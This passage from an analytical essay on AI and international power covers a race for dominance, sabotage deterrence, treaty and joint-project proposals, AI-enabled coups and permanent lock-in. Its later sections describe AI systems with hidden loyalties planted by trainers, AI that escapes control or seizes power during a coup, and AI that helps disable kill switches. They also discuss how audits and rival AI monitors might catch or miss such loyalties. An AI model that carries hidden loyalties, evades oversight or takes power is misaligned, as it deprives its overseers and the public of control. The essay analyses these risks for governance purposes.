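- keep its lead over other countries
- keep advanced AI from terrorists
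- avoid a war
- overcome any limits of hardware or software
- keep control of its AI systems
- turn better AI into a decisive advantage
- prevent anyone from using the project to seize power at home

If each of the seven had an 80% chance of success and they were independent, the chance of succeeding at all of them would be 21%. They would probably not be independent, since a well-run project would be better at most of them, but a lot still has to go right even if the United States wins the race. Losing control of the AI systems could be the worst failure, because the systems could then dominate the country's own people as well as its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues think losing control is highly likely if a country automates AI research at full speed.

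### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also object that a rival that expected to lose everything would attack a bid for dominance before it succeeded. They compare this to nuclear deterrence and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A rival could start with spying, then secretly damage the computer code or the chips, then openly attack the power and cooling of data centres. If these steps failed, it could bomb the data centres or threaten other targets.

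Protecting a project from all this would be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. The total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. They conclude that each superpower can already stop the others from gaining a monopoly, and that governments should preserve this ability, partly by agreeing not to fortify their data centres.

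Governments have considered or carried out similar attacks on nuclear programmes. The United States seriously considered crippling China's in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's enrichment machines around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later enriched far more uranium. Israel bombed nuclear sites in Iraq and Syria, and in June 2025 it attacked Iran's, with the United States joining days later. None of the targets had nuclear weapons at the time, whereas the United States or China could respond to the bombing of a data centre with hundreds of nuclear warheads.

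A government would therefore have to be very worried to bomb one. Suppose it thinks that doing nothing carries a 20% chance of foreign domination, and that an attack would halve that chance but carry a 5% chance of nuclear war. The attack is worthwhile if domination would be more than half as bad as nuclear war. If the government instead puts the chance of domination at 4%, the attack is worthwhile only if domination would be more than 2.5 times as bad as nuclear war. A government that misjudges the chance of domination might wait until too late or attack a project that was never going to succeed.

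Barnett and Scher doubt that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace for long. Projects would have to be exposed enough for rivals to monitor and damage them, yet secure enough to keep the AI from terrorists. If better methods let a country train powerful AI with fewer chips, its project might also become too small for rivals to find. The threat of sabotage makes trouble likely during a bid for dominance, but it gives little reason to think that every bid would fail.

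Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with RAND, considers whether the greatest danger lies in the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, or in the uncertain period before anyone has it. In that period, governments would have to decide whether to attack without knowing how close their rivals were to AGI.

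### RAND's scenarios and the case for balance

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (RAND, 2025) uses eight scenarios to examine the largest effects that AGI might have on world power. As Geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises them, centralised development strengthens the United States in "The New '90s", while decentralised development strengthens its rivals, especially China, in "Cold War 2". In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to halt development. RAND describes effects of this size as "perhaps unlikely", so the scenarios are better evidence of what governments should prepare for than of what will happen.

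AI that spreads quickly would make dominance by one country less likely, which some people see as an advantage. In *The AI Trilemma*, an interview published by CFR, the writer Sebastian Mallaby suggests that a somewhat stronger China might make the world more stable. He points out that the only country to drop atomic bombs did so when it had a monopoly on them. But the United States was already fighting Japan, and it dropped no more during the remaining four years of its monopoly. The stronger argument for a balance of power is that a country that can retaliate is harder to coerce.

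A balance of power between states would not necessarily protect people from their own governments. Amodei warns that several powers with advanced AI might each rule part of the world by repression, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Their populations would be unable to rebel, even though no power could conquer the others.

### Hegemony, world government or singleton

If one country did win, the result might be a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls major matters such as taxation and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. A world government with independent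 colonies in space would not be a singleton, because the colonies might one day challenge it.

A country that used AI to gain subnuclear dominance would probably be a hegemon, a state that leads others without governing them. It could win most conflicts and set many of the rules of trade, but Russia or China could still refuse its most important demands. A country with a strategic monopoly could order every other country to disarm and enforce the order. If it did, it would be a world government as the term is used here.

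The dominant state might not want to govern other countries any more closely than that. Aschenbrenner imagines that once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer its adversaries a deal. It would promise to stay out of their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI, and in return they would accept rules against the spread of dangerous AI. But somebody would have to check that they followed the rules and punish them if they didn't. A hegemon that feared losing its lead would therefore have a strong reason to control every other country's AI research permanently. It could describe this as nonproliferation, but the other countries would no longer be able to defend themselves against it.

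The United States did not use its atomic monopoly in this way, partly because it could not have used bombs to govern the countries it destroyed. AI might do much of the work of inspectors, police and administrators, so occupying a rival might cost far less than it would have in 1947. If AI develops that far, this would be the most important difference between the two cases. The leading state's restraint would also depend more on its intentions and less on the limits of its power.

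The leading state's constitution would offer foreigners only limited protection. The United States, for example, has about 4% of the world's population. If it controlled the world through AI and remained a perfect democracy at home, about 96% of the people under its authority would still have no vote.

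## Proposals for an international authority over AI

If one country could use AI to dominate the world, everyone else has reason to want an alternative. Governments could agree to ban such powerful AI or to build it together. Researchers have drafted detailed plans for both.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, fear that superintelligence would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like present methods. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) instead proposes that the United States and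 eight other democracies jointly build AGI, and eventually superintelligence. Its author calls the proposal work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

| | Treaty to halt development | Joint project |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and China, then as many countries as possible | The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany; others can buy shares |
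| Voting | The United States and China each have a veto | The United States has 52%; major decisions need two-thirds |
| Chips | All but small groups of AI chips go into monitored facilities | Half of the project's computing power is in the United States, half in other founding countries |
| Inspection | Inspectors in data centres, interviews with researchers, searches at short notice | Checks on large training runs outside the project |
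| Enforcement | Sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes | Exclusion from AI-related trade |
| Who holds the most capable AI | Present owners keep their models, and nobody may train better ones | The project, with each founder holding part of the model |

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Companies train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which gradually adjust it. The treaty would normally ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and smaller runs would need no permission. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is above the ceiling, so its makers could keep using it but could not train another like it.

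Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips. Governments would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place them in declared facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This looks feasible partly because one Taiwanese company makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and one Dutch company makes the machines needed to print them, though China is already building its own chip industry. In 1946 the American consultants similarly hoped to control uranium, which turned out to be less rare than they expected.

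Controlling chips would not be enough for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train AI with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years it would have fallen 243-fold, and the 16 chips could do in three days what had once taken two years. The treaty would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research into better AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited work. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked.

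Governments could watch the roughly 5,000 researchers at leading AI companies. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a small group with a new idea might need only ordinary computers. Nuclear inspectors mostly count material and check equipment, while AI inspectors would also have to find out what people were thinking about.

The treaty would be hardest to enforce against the two countries that led it. If American intelligence found signs of a secret data centre in China, the United States could ask for a challenge inspection, a search that the host country must allow within 24 hours. But an Executive Council has to order the search unanimously, and its first two members are the United States and China, so China could block it.

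The United States could then sabotage or bomb the site. The treaty would let any member take such "protective actions" if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. But China has nuclear weapons and might not accept that the treaty covered the strike. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence services. That may be realistic, but spying gives a government less assurance than open inspection would that the other side has no secret project.

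Other countries would have much less protection. They would have no veto, and the Executive Council could amend the treaty without their consent. The threat of attack would apply even to countries that had never joined. A member could leave after a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Others could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. For a country such as Brazil, this would be much like living under a world government, but only in matters of AI. The United States and China would run this powerful international authority together and have no authority above them. The treaty would not restrict their armies or nuclear weapons.

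Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. But they argue that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, which would be a much greater danger to freedom. This argument is strong if superintelligence is only a few years away. If it would take fifty years to build even without a treaty, governments would gain surveillance powers long before the treaty prevented that danger.

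The treaty grew out of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the danger of superintelligence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that the book argues much less fully that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe, and that governments must adopt one now, than it does for the danger itself. Scher and colleagues supply part of the argument for a treaty. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, a third country might catch up within a couple of years. These estimates support a global agreement over a national pause, but they do not show that the agreement would hold.

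### A joint project to build AGI

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes following the example of Intelsat, an organisation that governments founded in 1964 to build and own a worldwide system of communications satellites. The paper prefers this comparison to the more usual one with the Manhattan Project because AGI, like satellites, would have mainly commercial uses. Intelsat shows that countries can share a strategically important technology even when one of them is far ahead. But communications satellites could not have enabled anyone to take over the world, whereas AGI might.

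The AGI project would hire one or more companies to do the work, and might pay for training runs three to ten times as large as they would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts because a project far ahead of its rivals would have time to pause when its AI became dangerous. Members would promise not to train the most advanced models elsewhere. Under the draft treaty, a training run of more than 10²⁷ operations would need the project's permission. This limit is a thousand times higher than the one in the treaty to halt development.

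With 52% of the votes, the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as which company builds the AI, what principles it follows and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes. The other eight founders would have 15% between them, so all nine together would have 67%, just enough to pass a major decision. The main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty omits this condition.

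That omission could let the United States make every major decision without any other country. Companies could buy some of the 23% of shares on sale to other investors, but those shares would carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%.

Voting rules would not stop the American government from seizing the data centres on its territory. The founders' leaders would therefore all have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and give each founder a part. At least six of the nine founders would have to agree to unlock the weights.

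These are better safeguards than a promise, but they would probably protect the weights less well once the model was in use. The project has to unlock a model to run it, and a government with soldiers in the building might then be able to copy it or disconnect the switches, perhaps with the model's help. The other founders might also hesitate to shut down a system that by then ran their hospitals, factories and banks.

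China could join as an ordinary member, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make this easier. But China would be joining an organisation in which its main rival had a majority. The Soviet Union faced the same prospect in 1946. If China refused and trained its own advanced models, members would exclude it from AI-related trade. That might slow China down, but it would also give it a reason to make what it could no longer buy. In a comment on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, one reader doubts that a project with several governments could keep its technology from spreading. If the reader is right, the project would lose the lead that was supposed to give it time to be careful.

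The project would not begin as a world government, since it could not make China or Russia obey. It might become one if it built superintelligence well before anyone else. Forethought proposes that it promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty, but by then there might be no outsider strong enough to enforce the promise. The nine founding countries contain about 9% of the world's people, a small improvement on the 4% who live in the United States.

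The founders would have to replace their first agreement within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat also began with a temporary agreement, and its members later negotiated a permanent one that reduced American control. The other members could bargain because a communications network is useless without other countries to connect to. A country that controlled superintelligence might no longer need its partners, so the first agreement would have to include any terms that protect them.

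### Whether fear is creating demand

Neither plan has much chance unless governments become far more worried about AI. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not exist. Some experts are already very worried. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe.

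The wider public also favours caution. In 2025 Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly as a result. But the question did not mention an international authority, and someone can want stricter rules from Congress and still object to Chinese inspectors in an American data centre. In 1946 Gallup had asked Americans whether a world government should control their own armed forces, which would be a far greater concession than accepting domestic rules on AI.

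People who build AI have also called for limits. Amodei, who in 2024 had wanted democracies to gain a lasting lead, called in September 2026 for AI development to slow down. By contrast, most of the scientists who campaigned for international control in the late 1940s no longer ran the bomb programme. The head of an AI company can slow down his own company without a treaty, although he may lose customers to competitors that don't slow down.

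In the same month, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks. The White House announced that they would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments also promised a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American text refers to "super intelligence", while the Chinese text just says "AI". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the difference is smaller than it looks.

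On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described what he expected from the talks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two governments would compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge of them, and that they wanted to avoid misunderstandings. Bessent expected them to go on competing, and none of the aims he described would limit what either country could build. Scher and colleagues include AI hotlines among the preparations for their treaty, so the warning channel is a step towards it, although the hotline between Washington and Moscow did not end the nuclear arms race.

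The American government has opposed going much further. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. A year later, when Trump agreed to the warning channel, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His government's September 2026 accord with AI companies was voluntary, so companies could break it without breaking the law.

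Fear of AI has led to public support for regulation and some talks between governments, but very little demand for an authority that could overrule the United States. The treaty to halt development would give the United States a veto, and the joint project would give it a majority. The United States might accept either proposal after a disaster because neither could overrule it, but other countries would have little protection from the United States for the same reason.

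### How a few people could take control

A few insiders might also take control of an AI authority. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how someone could use AI to seize power in a country. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that even established democracies are at risk. AI that was better than the best people at planning, hacking and designing weapons could let plotters seize power without relying on soldiers and officials.

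- **Loyalty to a leader.** A head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow his orders, even illegal ones. He needs no secret plot, because he can present each replacement as a way to save money or improve defence.
- **Hidden loyalty.** Someone who helps to train an AI system makes it secretly obey him. It works normally for years, perhaps in several countries' armies, until he tells it to act. If AI systems train their own successors, they might pass the loyalty on.
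- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI far better than anyone else's. They use it to plan a coup, break into military computers or design new weapons, while their opponents have to rely on weaker systems.

In the interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin 2025), Davidson also considers how a coup could happen without an existing army. Private groups could build their own AI-controlled forces, or elected leaders could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power.

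If the treaty worked, nobody would have AI capable enough for most of these plots, although the officials who controlled the world's AI chips would still have unusual power. The joint project would instead put the most capable AI in one organisation, which would make exclusive access more dangerous. But it would also give nine governments a reason to watch each other, and most of them would lose a great deal if one leader took over.

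Hidden loyalty would be an especially serious problem for the joint project. Suppose five engineers at the company that trains the model make it secretly loyal to their boss. The founders then encrypt the weights, divide them correctly, vote to unlock them and put the model to work in all nine countries. Every safeguard against theft would have worked, but the boss would have an agent in each government. If several companies were competing instead, he might control only one of them.

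A plotter who used AI to seize power might not keep it. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotter would have to trust the AI with weapons and could not easily have people supervise it during the coup. If the AI had goals of its own, it could take power for itself. That risk might deter a sensible plotter, but the history of coups suggests that some plotters are reckless.

### Whether AI could make a government permanent

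Someone who captured a world authority would still face the problems that have ended earlier dictatorships. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI could solve most of them. They define lock-in as an event after which some important feature of the long-term future is much less uncertain. They claim that an institution could use AGI to pursue almost any goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

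An institution could preserve a detailed record of what it was meant to do. Written constitutions leave many questions open, but an AI system that had learned the founders' views could answer new ones long after their deaths. The system could also copy itself. Suppose there are ten copies, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the institution replaces any that fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in 10²⁰, or about one in 100 billion over a billion years. A worldwide disaster could still destroy all ten at once, so a careful institution would spread them widely and eventually put some in space.

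AI systems, which do not age, would then do all the work the institution needed to survive. Their goals might change as they learned, so the institution could regularly reset them or ask a fresh copy of the original system to judge difficult cases. It could also ask many systems with slightly different experiences the same question and follow the majority.

An institution that already dominated the world could stop anyone from becoming strong enough to challenge it. Its loyal AI systems would far outnumber those of its opponents, and it could watch everyone closely enough to prevent them from building powerful weapons or leaving for other planets.

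Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are least sure that the AI systems would stay faithful to their goals. A majority vote corrects random errors, but not a change that affects every system in the same way. After 10,000 years, an original copy would know nothing about how the world had changed, and whoever explained the changes could influence its answer. The researchers suggest explaining the changes to several copies in different ways and letting the copies argue. As a last resort, the institution could halt all progress in philosophy and technology so that no new questions arose. The option to stagnate makes the researchers especially confident that a society on Earth could stay stable for millions of years.

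They also admit that nobody yet knows how to give advanced AI the goals its makers intend. If that problem remains unsolved, an attempt to create a permanent dictatorship might instead lock in rule by AI systems with goals nobody chose.

Caplan thought totalitarian systems changed mainly because their leaders died, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, most dictators fall for other reasons, such as coups, revolts and defeat in war, and AI that replaced soldiers would do much more to keep rulers in power than medicine that kept them alive.

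All this shows at most that lock-in could become possible. Holden Karnofsky chose lock-in as one of the weakest points in his own argument that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and his colleagues later filled in many of the steps, but they did not try to estimate how likely lock-in is. They observe that if the world has some fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% within a thousand years. But the yearly chance could fall if people saw the danger and worked to reduce it.

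Lock-in could also protect things worth keeping. An institution might permanently prevent anyone from abolishing elections or using a terrible weapon, and let voters change everything else. It would still have to decide what counted as an election. If people could one day make digital copies of themselves, it would have to decide whether a billionaire with a million copies had a million votes. If it decided wrongly and nobody could correct it, the mistake would last as long as the protection did.

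### Shared control, audits and rival AI

Shared control works best against a government or official acting alone. It would be much harder for an American president to misuse a model if he needed five other founding members to unlock it. Shared control would help less if most of the founding members wanted to keep power over the rest of the world, and it would not help at all if the model had a hidden loyalty that none of them knew about.

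Outside auditors could guard against hidden loyalties in an AI by checking its training data, recording every change to the model and testing how it responds to illegal orders. If three audits each have a 70% chance of finding a hidden loyalty and are independent, at least one will find it 97% of the time. If all three use the same tests, a loyalty missed by one will probably be missed by the others, and the chance may be little better than 70%. The auditors would probably need AI to help them, and it should come from a different developer, because an AI trained by the same engineers might share the hidden loyalty.

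An AI system that openly obeyed one leader would be easier to discover, since this would be written in its instructions. But someone would still have to make the leader change them, and auditors who report to him could not force him to. The founders of the joint project could threaten to shut down its data centres, which is a good reason to give them that power before the AI becomes too important to turn off.

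Rival AI systems could check one another continuously and help their owners resist a coup. They would have to be roughly equally capable, because a much weaker system might not detect what a stronger one was doing. But keeping several equally advanced developers would bring back the race that the joint project was supposed to end. As a compromise, the project could hire two or three companies to train separate models and examine one another's work. This would cost more, and one organisation would still pay them all, but a few dishonest engineers could no longer corrupt every model.

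The treaty to halt development would preserve some balance between rivals by stopping them all at about the same level, but the halt would also make a successful breakout more valuable. If one country secretly kept improving its methods at the old rate for five years while every other country obeyed, it could then get as much from one chip as the others could from 243.
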